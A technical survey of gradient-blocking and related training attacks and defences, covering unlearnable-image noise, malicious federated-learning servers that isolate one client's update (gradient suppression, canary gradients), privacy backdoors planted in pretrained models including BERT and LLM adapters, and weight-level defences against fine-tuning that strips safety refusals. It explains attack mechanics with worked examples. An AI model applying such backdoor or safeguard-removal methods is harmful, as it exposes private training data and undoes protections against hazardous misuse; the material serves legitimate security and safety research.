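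Zhu and colleagues raise a second objection, that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable images still classify over 30% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas deep networks can fall to 10%. They propose that effective noise reduces the mutual information between a network's responses to clean and noisy versions of the images, making one less useful for predicting the other. Across the types of noise they tested, larger reductions generally went with larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). The measure helped them design stronger noise, but it is less satisfying as an explanation, because a network that responds to the noise instead of the picture would show such a reduction whatever the cause.

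Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on gradients in *When Priors Backfire*, where they measured how far the weights moved during training. In networks trained from scratch, the weights moved much less with loss-minimizing noise than with clean images. But they added up the changes from epoch to epoch, so the measurement can't show whether the gradients were small from the start or only after the network had learned the noise.

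The two accounts of loss-minimizing noise are compatible if the network first learns the noise as a shortcut. Its loss then falls, leaving too little gradient for it to learn anything else. Other kinds of unlearnable data don't block gradients in this sense. For example, *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) analyses a method that applies a different filter to each class, and attributes the damage to gradients that point in a poor direction for clean images.

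### Countermeasures

Anyone who wants to train on protected images can try to counteract the noise with adversarial training, which changes each image slightly at every step to raise its loss, then trains the network on the changed version. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that this breaks the protection because the changes can still raise the loss considerably on images with loss-minimizing noise, which gives the network something to learn again. The paper proposes noise that minimizes the loss after such changes.

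Zhu and colleagues compared these types of noise with their own on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The budget in adversarial training is the most it may change any pixel. Lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Countermeasure | Clean images | Loss-minimizing noise | Robust version | Noise by Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 24.17% | 22.94% | 9.95% |
| Cutout (hiding part of each image) | 95.53% | 22.90% | 26.49% | 10.13% |
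| Adversarial training, budget 4/255 | 89.77% | 84.29% | 39.45% | 31.79% |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 85.10% | 84.57% | 85.99% | 70.56% |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 83.12% | 82.94% | 82.20% | 81.93% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 88.17% | 86.30% | 85.24% | 84.99% |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.82% | 71.70% | 29.61% | 19.29% |
| AVA, a purification method | 89.15% | 86.62% | 86.28% | 86.18% |

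JPEG compression is the obvious defense to try first, since it takes little compute and worked against every type of noise in this comparison. It also removes real detail, so even networks trained on clean images become 6 to 11 points less accurate. A larger adversarial training budget has a similar drawback. The robust noise still mostly prevents learning at a budget of 4/255 but not at 8/255, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got networks to learn from data containing it just by changing the adversarial training settings.

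Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced orthogonal projection, which exploits the shortcut that the noise creates. It trains a linear classifier on the noisy images, then removes from every image the directions that the classifier uses. This takes far less computation than adversarial training, but the table shows that newer noise remains effective against it.

Whoever trains the model also has the advantage of time. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that an owner can't change a photograph once others have copied it, so the noise has to withstand every countermeasure that anyone invents later. New countermeasures are still appearing, such as the one in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

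### Pretrained and larger models

Most of these tests train a network from random weights, but many developers start from a pretrained one. Li, Xu and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained network is enough to defeat much of the protection. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 61.82% accuracy with loss-minimizing noise and 82.72% with another type of noise, compared with 84.10% on clean images. Its weights moved about as far as they did on clean data. The network could already recognize real features, so it didn't depend on the noise to lower its loss.

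Making the noise with a pretrained network hardly helped, as accuracy fell only to 59.84%. The team's own method, BAIT, strengthens each class's noise pattern until adding it to images of other classes makes a pretrained network classify them as that class. Each image then gets the pattern for its own class, which is a stronger cue than the picture. This reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy to 14.40%. BAIT still worked after JPEG compression at quality 20, with accuracy at 27.48%, but at quality 10 accuracy rose to 68.08%. The team did not report tests against adversarial training or purification. BAIT also needs almost all the images to be poisoned, since accuracy was 71.88% when 10% were left clean.

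The method is spreading to other kinds of data. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, cites versions for paired images and text, others generated from text descriptions, and others with provable guarantees. The networks in the experiments are still small by current standards. The largest in the papers by Zhu and colleagues and by Li, Xu and colleagues include ViT-B, an image model with about 86 million weights. Trained from scratch, it reached 27.35% accuracy with loss-minimizing noise and 15.51% with the noise by Zhu and colleagues. Pretrained models of this family resisted older noise better than pretrained convolutional networks did, in one case keeping over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Neither paper tests a large language model. Such models have usually been extensively pretrained before fine-tuning, so noise that works only on untrained networks would probably do little to them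 at that stage. Publishers who want to prevent fine-tuning have instead tried to build resistance into the weights.

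## Malicious servers that zero their clients' gradients in federated learning

A malicious federated learning server can block gradients to steal data rather than to damage the model. A client's update can reveal the private data it was computed from, for instance through gradient inversion, the technique Li and colleagues used to make their poisoned digits. The usual protection is secure aggregation, which hides each update behind random masks that cancel out when the updates are summed.

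Secure aggregation hides each client's update and gives the server only the sum. With a thousand clients, the sum reveals little about any one of them, but if 999 of the updates are zero, it equals the remaining client's update. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can arrange this by sending different models to different clients in the same round, an attack they call gradient suppression. The target gets the real model, and everyone else gets one with a dead layer. The attack works without breaking the cryptography because clients compute their updates from whatever weights the server sends.

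### Killing a layer on purpose

The server can block gradients more easily than the library supplier who reorders weights, because it can set every weight to any value. If all of a layer's weights are zero and its biases are zero or below, no input produces a positive pre-activation, so ReLU passes back no gradient. This includes pre-activations of exactly zero, where training software treats ReLU's slope as zero. Negative weights also work if the inputs can't be negative, and a large negative bias is enough if the server knows the range of the inputs.

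In a plain stack of ReLU layers, killing the first layer is enough, as long as the later biases are also zero or negative.

Batch normalization probably weakens the reordering attack, but it is no obstacle here. A normalization layer standardizes its input and then computes

γ · x̂ + β

where x̂ is the standardized input and the scale γ and shift β are trainable. Negative weights before such a layer would achieve little, because standardizing recentres the values. The server instead sets γ and β to zero, so the layer outputs zero for every input and the ReLU after it passes no gradient back. If the server does this to every normalization layer, skip connections don't help, because they have only zeros to carry.

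Pasquini and colleagues also describe a version for other activation functions, which uses the last two layers. The server sets the final layer's weights to zero, which makes the gradients of all earlier layers zero because the chain rule multiplies by those weights. The final weights would still receive a gradient, so the server also makes the second-to-last layer output zero. Suitable biases are enough to do this for most activation functions. A logistic sigmoid never reaches zero, but a large negative bias brings it close enough.

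The final bias still gets a gradient, as it does after any dead layer. The server can choose an architecture without a final bias or ignore that part of the sum. In a ResNet-50 that sorts images into 1,000 classes, the final biases are 1,000 of roughly 25 million parameters, and Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images without them.

### Four clients and one visible update

In a small example, the network has one hidden ReLU unit and the loss is ½(p − y)², where p is the prediction and y is the label. The real model has incoming weight w = 0.5, bias b = 0, outgoing weight v = 2 and final bias c = 0, so it predicts x for any positive input x. The dead model is the same except that w = 0 and b = −1. Each of four clients has one training example, and the server targets client 4.

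| Client | Model received | Input x, target y | Gradient for w | For b | For v | For c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dead | 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | Dead | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Dead | 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Real | 4, 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 8 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

The server receives only the bottom row. Dividing the gradient for w by the gradient for b gives 8/2 = 4, which is client 4's private input. The gradient for b is the error times v, so the error was 1. The network predicted 4, so the correct answer was 3. Only the last column mixes the clients' gradients. If all four clients had received the real model, the sums for w and b would have been 20 and 4, and the same division would have given 5, which is not any client's input.

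Here each client computes a single gradient per round. In federated averaging, each client instead takes several training steps and returns its new weights. A dead layer stays dead through all of them, so the silenced clients return the weights they received, apart from the final bias. The server can subtract these:

client 4's new weights = sum of returned weights − 3 × weights of the dead model

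With a learning rate of 0.01, client 4's first step changes w from 0.5 to 0.42 and b from 0 to −0.02. If the clients stopped after this step, the returned weights would add up to 0.42 for w and −3.02 for b. Subtracting the dead model's contribution of 0 and −3 leaves client 4's values, 0.42 and −0.02.

The attack works with any number of clients but exposes only one client's update per round. A server that wanted every client's update would need one attack round per client, and could run ordinary rounds in between.

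Suppressing the other clients' gradients gives the server the target's individual update, as it would have had without secure aggregation, but the server still has to recover the data from that update. Client 4 had a single example, which made the division exact. A real client averages gradients over a batch, so the server has to use gradient inversion, which gets harder as batches grow and as clients take more local steps. The server can improve its chances by sending the target a model designed to leak more.

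### Two parameters that reveal one example

Gradient suppression is easy to notice because most clients find that their model doesn't learn. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed the canary gradient, an attack that is harder to notice and reveals only whether the target's batch contained a particular example.

The server picks one channel of a normalization layer, with scale γ and shift β. It sends the target client a model already trained so that γ · x̂ + β is positive for the example the server is looking for and negative otherwise. The ReLU that follows then passes a gradient to γ and β only if the example is in the target's batch. In the model it sends to every other client, the server sets γ and β to zero, so neither parameter receives a gradient and the rest of the network trains normally. In the sum of all clients' gradients, the gradient for these two parameters therefore comes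 only from the target. If it isn't zero, the server concludes that the target has the example.

In tests on a ResNet-20, the two parameters made up about 0.0007% of the total. The server needs the target image and a set of other images of the same general kind, which teach the model what not to respond to. These other images can come from a different dataset than the clients' data. The tests covered all six pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with 50 target images each. Accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst configuration.

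The canary never missed an image that was present, so all its errors were false alarms, typically set off by similar-looking images. The team tested each batch with and without the sought image, so an accuracy of 99% implies false alarms on about 2% of the batches without it. If only one batch in a hundred contained the image, about two thirds of the alarms would be false. An alarm therefore tells a server much more if it already suspects a particular client than if it is searching through many clients.

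Local training could also overwrite the canary. With a learning rate of 0.001 and several local steps, accuracy still stayed around 97%, and a lower rate, which the server can normally set, preserved it better. The silenced channels in the other clients' models can't recover, whatever the learning rate.

The network in these tests used layer normalization, which standardizes each example separately, instead of batch normalization. Batch normalization would make the attack trivial, because clients would also send back average activations, which would show directly whether the channel had fired. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a server could train canaries for broader properties, such as whether a client has pictures of red cars, but they tested only canaries for single images.

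### Units that store one input and then switch off

A dead unit keeps its last weights, so it can also store data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, use this to attack people who download pretrained models. The attacker tampers with a model's weights once and publishes the model. A victim fine-tunes it on private data, and the attacker then reads individual training examples out of the final weights. The attacker doesn't see any updates during training, so a stored example has to survive thousands of further training steps.

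The attacker sets up a ReLU unit that very few inputs can switch on. When an input x̂ does so, the gradient is g · x̂ for the unit's weights and g for its bias, where g is the gradient that reaches the unit's output. Dividing one by the other gives x̂, as in the four-client example. The same update also has to switch the unit off for good. After a step with learning rate η, the unit's pre-activation for any input x is

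new z = old z − η · g · (x̂ · x + 1)

If inputs are never negative, the term in brackets is at least 1, so a large positive g makes the pre-activation negative for every input.

Suppose a unit has weight 1 and bias −0.9, and inputs lie between 0 and 1. Only inputs above 0.9 switch it on. The victim trains on an input of 0.95 with a learning rate of 0.05, and g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output, is 100. The weight falls by 4.75 to −3.75 and the bias falls by 5 to −5.9, so the unit is dead. The attacker, who knows the starting values, divides the change in weight by the change in bias, 4.75 by 5, to recover the input of 0.95.

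To make g large, the attacker multiplies the unit's output by a large weight in a later layer. The amplified signal outweighs the rest of the network and pushes the prediction towards an arbitrary class. If that class is wrong, g is positive and the unit shuts. If it is right, g is negative and the unit opens wider, so later inputs overwrite the first. With C classes, the attack fails in this way with probability about 1/C.

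Feng and Tramèr used 64 units to store training images in a small fully connected network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most of the reconstructions they show are indistinguishable from the originals after 20 epochs. With ten classes, about six of the 64 units should fail because the guessed class is correct. Others stored a blend of two images because both were in the same batch and activated the same unit.

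Transformers are much harder to attack. They process text word by word and images patch by patch, so a simple trap would catch single words from many sentences. Feng and Tramèr built families of units in which each unit responds to one position in the input, and only when the average of the whole input matches a chosen pattern. Transformers also commonly use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that never becomes completely flat, so later inputs still contribute to the gradient. They reduced this effect by scaling the signals until GELU behaved almost like ReLU.

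The method recovered recognizable grey images from a vision transformer and nearly perfect questions from BERT, an older language model. But it uses some of the network's capacity, which reduces accuracy. On Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, the original vision transformer reached 95.0% test accuracy, a version cut down to make space for the attack reached 91.3%, and the tampered version reached 82.6%. Units that fail to shut can also ruin a transformer during fine-tuning, and the main results come from runs where this didn't happen. Feng and Tramèr suggest starting from a larger model to hide the loss in accuracy, but they did not try this.

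Their victims fine-tuned every weight with plain gradient descent. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea closer to current practice, with a federated server attacking clients that fine-tune only small add-on modules called adapters, using Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam's running averages normally mix gradients from many steps, which makes an update hard to invert. The server avoids this mixing by giving each training example its own unit, which learns from no other example. The tampered adapter adds the same number to every entry of the model's internal representation. The layer normalization that follows subtracts the average, which removes that number, so the adapter has no effect on the model's output.

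The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning examples across four language models, the largest with about 3 billion weights. It assumes that secure aggregation is in use and that the server has public text resembling the clients' data, although Shi and colleagues report that the attack still works reasonably well across datasets.

Someone who controls the training code can protect stored data more directly. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes code that writes training examples into chosen weights and blocks those weights' gradients so that training can't erase the examples. The data remained readable after the model was compressed, and most participants in a small user study didn't notice that the training code was malicious. Attackers can also get such data without blocking gradients. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker trains a language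 model to repeat, on request, the data it is later fine-tuned on, and then needs only to query the fine-tuned model.

### What clients can check

The simplest defense against gradient suppression is for clients to withhold any gradient that is zero. Secure aggregation requires a minimum number of participants before the server can unmask the sum, so if the three silenced clients in the example drop out, only the target is left and the server can't unmask its gradient. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the target can't detect the attack on its own, because the model it receives is genuine.

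The test has to ignore the final bias, whose gradient is nonzero for all three silenced clients. A server could probably also evade a test for an all-zero gradient by leaving a few other weights with nonzero gradients, though it would lose those entries of the target's update. The canary gradient leaves the most gradients nonzero. Its two zeros among hundreds of thousands of gradients look normal, especially late in training, when many gradients are zero anyway.

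A better check is that everyone received the same model, since both attacks by Pasquini and colleagues depend on sending different ones. Clients could exchange signed fingerprints of their models, at the cost of an extra round of messages. The team's other proposal builds the check into the masks. Suppose clients 1 and 2 share a secret s, and F is a function that turns the secret and a model into random-looking numbers:

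client 1 sends: update 1 + F(s, model 1)

client 2 sends: update 2 − F(s, model 2)

If the models are identical, the masks cancel. If they differ at all, the sum is noise. This adds no extra round.

Later protocols have adopted the idea. In *Armadillo* (2025), clients report fingerprints, and the protocol excludes any client whose fingerprint differs from the majority's. Under gradient suppression, most clients hold the dead model, so the protocol would exclude the target, the one client that needs protecting. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), clients compare authentication codes and stop if they differ. Such checks are still far from universal. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still lists inconsistent models as a threat, and *No More Guessing* (2026), which presents another malicious-server attack, assumes that clients apply whatever weights they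 receive.

Checking that all clients received the same model also has limits. Some systems let clients work on different versions of the model at once, so a mismatch there is normal. If a server sends every client the same canary, it can still learn that some client has the target example, though not which one. The check also doesn't protect against data-storing units, because the server can send the same ones to every client.

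Fake clients are a more basic problem. Gilbert (2022) argues in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* that a dishonest server could invent all the participants but one. It would know the fake clients' updates and could subtract them from the sum to recover the real client's update, without blocking any gradients or sending clients different models. The protocols that Pasquini and colleagues attack, and the defences they propose, rule this out by assuming that a trusted authority vouches for each client's identity. Gilbert doubts that clients can rely on such an authority.

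Clients can also examine the model's weights. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) has each client take five trial steps on 128 of its own examples before real training starts. After each step, the client records the mean, spread and largest absolute value of the weights in a few layers that attackers tend to alter. It then works out how many standard deviations each figure has moved from its earlier values, and refuses to take part if any has moved too far. This took less than a second, but on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card rather than a phone.

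Wang and Li report these scores for only one attack, which alters the final layer to isolate one class's gradients. It produced scores of up to almost 100 billion, while those of an untampered ResNet-18 stayed below 4,000. The screening might miss gradient suppression. Only the final bias of a silenced network changes during the trial steps, so most of the recorded figures stay constant, and the client would have to treat that as the warning. The screening might also miss a canary in a layer normalization layer, because it doesn't cover those layers.

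Wang and Li conclude that attacks by malicious servers are not a serious threat in practice, partly because several local training steps overwrite what the server planted. This is a reasonable objection to attacks that need finely tuned weights, but it doesn't apply to a dead layer, which stays dead through any number of steps. The canary's accuracy of around 97% after local training is also evidence against the objection.

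Wei (2026) proposes *TriShield*, a defence against the language-model attack by Shi and colleagues. The client first resets any adapter units whose weights are nearly constant or nearly copies of one another. It then uses public text to fill Adam's running averages before the private data arrives, so the server can no longer work backwards from an update. Finally, it removes any part of the update outside the directions in which public text would move the adapter. Wei reports that no reconstruction succeeded on two models of up to about a billion weights. The proof that nothing leaks is less reassuring, because it assumes that the stored data lies entirely outside the directions the client keeps. In the GPT-2 test the client kept only about 12% of the gradient, so the claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy needs testing on harder tasks.

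People who download pretrained models have fewer defenses. In a second paper titled *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen, Marchyok and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums. Users could then detect an altered copy of a well-known model, but not tampering by the publisher itself.

Adding noise to the updates doesn't require recognizing the attack, but in many systems the server adds it after summing the updates, and a malicious server can skip that step. Clients can add their own noise, which hides more but lowers accuracy. Gilbert proposes scaling the noise to the number of clients, since averaging many clients' updates cancels much of it in the shared model.

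Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can reveal about any one example. The limit is set by a number, ε, with lower values giving stronger protection. Developers often accept a high ε because they assume real attackers can't get near the limit. Feng and Tramèr calculated that a tampered model brings an attacker to about 72% of the limit at ε = 8. At that level, some outcomes are roughly 300 times as likely if a given example was in the training data as if it was not. A client who doesn't trust the model's source therefore needs a much lower ε, which reduces accuracy.

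## Released weights built to resist fine-tuning

The publisher of a pretrained model may also want other people's training to fail. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep training it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this makes its safeguards much easier to remove than those of a closed model. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The publisher can't control what people do with the model after release, so any resistance has to be built into the weights. As with unlearnable data, the person blocking the training is usually the defender.

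*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes spectral deformation (SpecDef), which leaves a model's outputs unchanged but makes further training very hard. It makes the network so sensitive to some of its weights that the only safe training steps are too small to achieve much of anything. No units die, and the gradients may even grow. The method is nearly the reverse of Grosse and colleagues' attack on sigmoid networks, in which tiny weights made the gradients vanish.

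### Why high curvature forces small steps

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the gradient is reliable only over a very short distance, and a longer step overshoots. Let L be the smoothness constant, an upper limit on the curvature. The best safe learning rate for gradient descent is 1/L, and training diverges at rates above 2/L.

For gradient descent, Rosati and colleagues give the number of steps as

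steps ≥ (L · D)² / ε²

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is how small the gradient must become. For Nesterov's method, the fastest possible method that uses only gradients, the figure on a bowl-shaped (convex) loss is

steps ≥ √(2 · L · D² / ε) − 1

where ε is now the allowed gap between the loss and its minimum. Doubling L quadruples the first number and multiplies the second by about 1.4. A publisher could also try to increase D, but fine-tuning starts close to the weights it is looking for, and earlier attempts to increase the distance didn't work.

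Both formulas give a number of steps that guarantees success. A high L therefore removes the guarantee of fast training but doesn't prove that training will be slow. The limit on the learning rate is a more direct obstacle.

Suppose a model computes p = w · x₁ + u · x₂, with w = 1 and u = 0. It correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), and it outputs 0 for the input (0, 1). Someone wants it to output 1 for both, so they train it on both examples with the loss ½(p − y)² for each, where y is the target output. The gradient for u is initially −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, every step halves the remaining error.

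Before releasing the model, the publisher replaces w with two weights in a row, a = 1,000 and c = 0.001:

p = c · a · x₁ + u · x₂

Every output is the same as before, but a small change in c now has a thousand times the effect. If a rounding error turns the first output into 1.001, the gradient for c is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers c by 0.5, which moves the output to about −499, and the next step makes the error far larger.

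The curvature along c is a², or one million, so the learning rate has to stay below two millionths. At a rate of one millionth, the gradient for u is still −1, but each step removes only a millionth of the error, so halving the error takes about 693,000 steps instead of one.

Most of the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient, so the limit arises slightly differently. AdamW would move c and u by roughly equal amounts, but the change in c would affect the output a thousand times as much. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below 10^−6. They suggest starting with a multiplier of about a million, which should leave no usable learning rate.

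### Raising the curvature without changing the outputs

A real layer has a weight matrix W instead of a single weight. The matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The largest, σ₁(W), is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Rosati and colleagues proved that it sets a floor under the curvature:

L ≥ σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

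H is the Hessian of the loss, and A and C collect the factors the chain rule brings in from the rest of the network. The two angles describe how well the directions W stretches most line up with those factors. If the angles stay the same, a thousandfold increase in σ₁(W) raises the lower bound a thousandfold. The bound is zero if either cosine is zero, so the publisher is more likely to succeed by enlarging several singular values in several layers.

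The team checked this on tiny three-layer networks, for which they could compute the whole Hessian of the output. When they raised σ₁(W) from 1 to 1,000, the largest curvature rose from about 1.5 to 580 on average, and the average lower bound was 309.

To keep the outputs unchanged, the publisher adds a compensating layer. Any matrix can be written as W = U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. The publisher multiplies the largest of these by α to get Σ′, and releases two matrices in place of W:

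W′ = U Σ′ Vᵀ

K = U Σ (Σ′)⁻¹ Uᵀ

K shrinks exactly the directions that W′ over-stretches, so K · W′ = W. In the example above, a was W′ and c was K. There is no activation function between the two layers, because one would prevent them from cancelling.

For language models, the team usually changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. Scores on four standard benchmarks moved by at most one point, even when α was one billion. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, took under 15 seconds. Treating every layer would roughly double a model's size.

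### Relearning hazardous biology

For their main comparison, Rosati and colleagues took language models that developers had trained to forget hazardous biology, fine-tuned them on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP-Bio benchmark, and tested them on 255 others. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) had doubled, or after 510 steps. They counted doubled perplexity as a collapse and a success for the defence, because an attacker wants a working model.

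The table gives the average number of steps over three runs, with the final accuracy in brackets. Rosati and colleagues call the base model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the comparison but Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their appendix.

| Protection | What it does | Accuracy before | Learning rate 10^−6 | Learning rate 3 × 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| ELM | Erases knowledge of a topic | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 20 (67.1%) |
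| RMU | Scrambles internal responses to hazardous text | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| RepNoise | Pushes those responses towards random noise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on hazardous text | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 66 (61.8%) |
| ELM, then SpecDef with α = 10,000 | Adds high curvature | 20.4% | 10 (19.5%), collapsed | 10 (19.5%), collapsed |

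Several of the earlier methods looked strong at the lowest learning rate, but all of them failed within 70 steps at the highest. The model with SpecDef never relearned the material. It collapsed within ten steps at all five rates tested, and its accuracy stayed below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

These runs broke the model instead of training it slowly. An attacker could respond by using a lower learning rate and training for longer, which the comparison doesn't cover. The team stopped at 10^−6 because lower rates never succeeded within 510 steps.

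Their experiments on an image generator show why the multiplier α has to be large enough to rule this out. They tried to restore Van Gogh's style to a version of Stable Diffusion that had lost it. With α = 10,000, the model resisted at a learning rate of 10^−4, but at 10^−6 it recovered the style about as well as an unprotected model. With α = 1,000,000, it still resisted at 10^−7.

A multiplier that is too small can also help the attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without making training diverge. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b to give harmful answers took 580 steps without protection and about 16 with α = 1,000, although at least one of the three runs at that setting collapsed. With α = 10,000, all three runs collapsed within ten steps.

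### What SpecDef cannot prevent

SpecDef also blocks harmless training. A hospital trying to adapt the model to its own records would see the same collapse as someone trying to make a weapon, so the publisher loses one of the main benefits of releasing weights.

It also offers little security against experts. Rosati and colleagues proved that someone who understands the method can restore fast training using resources that grow linearly with model size. Under standard assumptions about the network, their result applies to every method that slows training by raising the curvature. They recommend such methods for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing safeguards, and for deterring attackers with little skill or money, but don't expect the methods to stop a state that wants to develop weapons.

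The paper also uses the transformation to attack models with earlier protections. A mild version made most of these models much easier to retrain. At a learning rate where the RepNoise model had resisted retraining for 510 steps, the altered model passed 60% after about 26. Rosati and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods leave the model in a region unusually flat for harmful data, where ordinary steps make little progress, and that higher curvature removes this protection.

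They report no attempt to sabotage another developer's training. A malicious publisher could use the same mechanism to release a useful model that collapses whenever a customer fine-tunes it. But a collapse within ten steps is easy to notice, and the customer could switch to another model after losing very little computing time.

### Blocking gradients only for harmful examples

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to avoid blocking harmless training. Their method does set gradients to zero, but only for examples that resemble harmful ones. They add a fixed layer after the model's last transformer layer. If h is the model's internal representation of a word, written as a row of numbers, the layer computes

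output = (h · M · hᵀ) · h

The publisher chooses the symmetric matrix M so that h · M = 0 for a set of harmful examples. Every term in the layer's gradient contains h · M, so no gradient from those examples reaches the earlier layers. Other examples generally have a non-zero h · M and can still train the model. A second added layer reverses the distortion so that the model's answers stay the same.

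Implemented literally, this would also erase the harmful examples in the forward pass. If h · M is exactly zero, the output is zero, and later layers cannot recover h. The working version approximates this with a gate that cuts the gradient whenever h · M is close enough to zero. The publisher sets the threshold before release using known harmful data, and new harmful examples tend to fall below it too.

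In six combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning on harmful data left the rate of harmful answers close to its level before release. On the easier datasets, most harmless examples still got through. The trade-off between blocking harmful examples and letting harmless ones through was clearer on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless questions and answers.

This selectivity works only if the attacker cannot delete, bypass or replace the added layers, which is a strong assumption. Huang and colleagues call this setting a partially protected release, in which most weights are open but encryption or another measure secures a small part. They also assume that the attacker has one graphics processor and about a hundred harmful examples. SpecDef needs no protected part, but it doesn't distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones.

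### Attackers who train for longer

Other methods resist fine-tuning without blocking gradients or raising the curvature. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which repeatedly simulates hundreds of steps of malicious fine-tuning and records how far the weights move. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests both at its current weights and after that movement.

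On a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER reduced the success rate of harmful requests after an attack to 18.2%, from 56.0% with ordinary safety training. The model could still learn grade-school mathematics. The attack data came from the same collection as the simulated attacks. With data from a different source, the success rate was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

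Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six earlier defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one at release. On Llama-3.1 at the highest rate, the protected models became almost as harmful as the unprotected one. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some runs produced a harmful model only with a loss of general ability. The study did not include SpecDef, PATCHER or the gradient gate, so it is unknown how they would do in the same test.

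Protection seems to last longer when hazardous text is removed before pretraining than when a finished model is changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning hazardous biology than methods applied after pretraining. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, a filtered model took 126 steps to pass 60% at the highest learning rate, about twice as many as TAR. However, the filtered model had a different base model and already scored 40.8% before the attack.

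The number of fine-tuning steps that any of these defences withstands can overstate its strength. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The same review found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

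## How far these attacks can be detected

Most of these attacks leave a trace, but often in a measurement that developers don't record. The table lists seven signals that a developer could watch. Few of the experiments measured anything besides loss and accuracy, so many of the entries are inferred from how the attacks work.

| Signal | In a healthy run | Attacks that change it | Attacks that barely change it |
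|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | Falls quickly, then levels off | Dead layers, min activation, reshuffled examples | A few dead units, neuron separation, canary gradient |
| Mean and variance of all weights | Match the chosen initialization | Zeroed layers, SpecDef | Reordered weights |
| Row and column means | Close to zero before training | Reordered weights | Anything that starts after initialization |
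| Share of dead units | Some dead units, but rarely most of a layer | Reordered weights, zeroed layers | Neuron separation, gradient canceling |
| Gradient size per layer | Above zero in every layer, smaller as the loss falls | Dead layers, gradient canceling, faults that make the norm infinite | Canary gradient, neuron separation |
| Accuracy per class | Differs between classes, but is similar from run to run | Sample dropping, neuron separation | Attacks that slow all classes equally |
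| Data order | No pattern from batch to batch | Reordered batches, reshuffled examples | A short ordered sequence |

### Loss curves and accuracy

A flat loss curve is easy to notice, so a careful attacker lets the network learn something. Grosse and colleagues plotted the training loss on Fashion-MNIST under a shift attack that roughly halved the accuracy, and found nothing suspicious. They argue that the victim doesn't know how low the loss should go or what accuracy is achievable. This is true of a new problem, but anyone who gets 50% on a standard benchmark will know that something is wrong.

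An attack can make the training loss lower than normal. In one of the batch-reordering attacks by Shumailov and colleagues, the training loss on CIFAR-10 ended at 0.02, compared with 0.13 for random order, while the test loss was 2.09 instead of 0.42. A developer who sees a low training loss and a high test loss will usually diagnose overfitting and look for more data.

Accuracy per class (recall) reveals attacks that overall accuracy hides, but some classes are always harder than others. In the clean CIFAR-10 networks trained by Yuan and colleagues, recall was 91.7% for one class and 68.1% for another. Low recall for a class is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless the same class did better in earlier runs.

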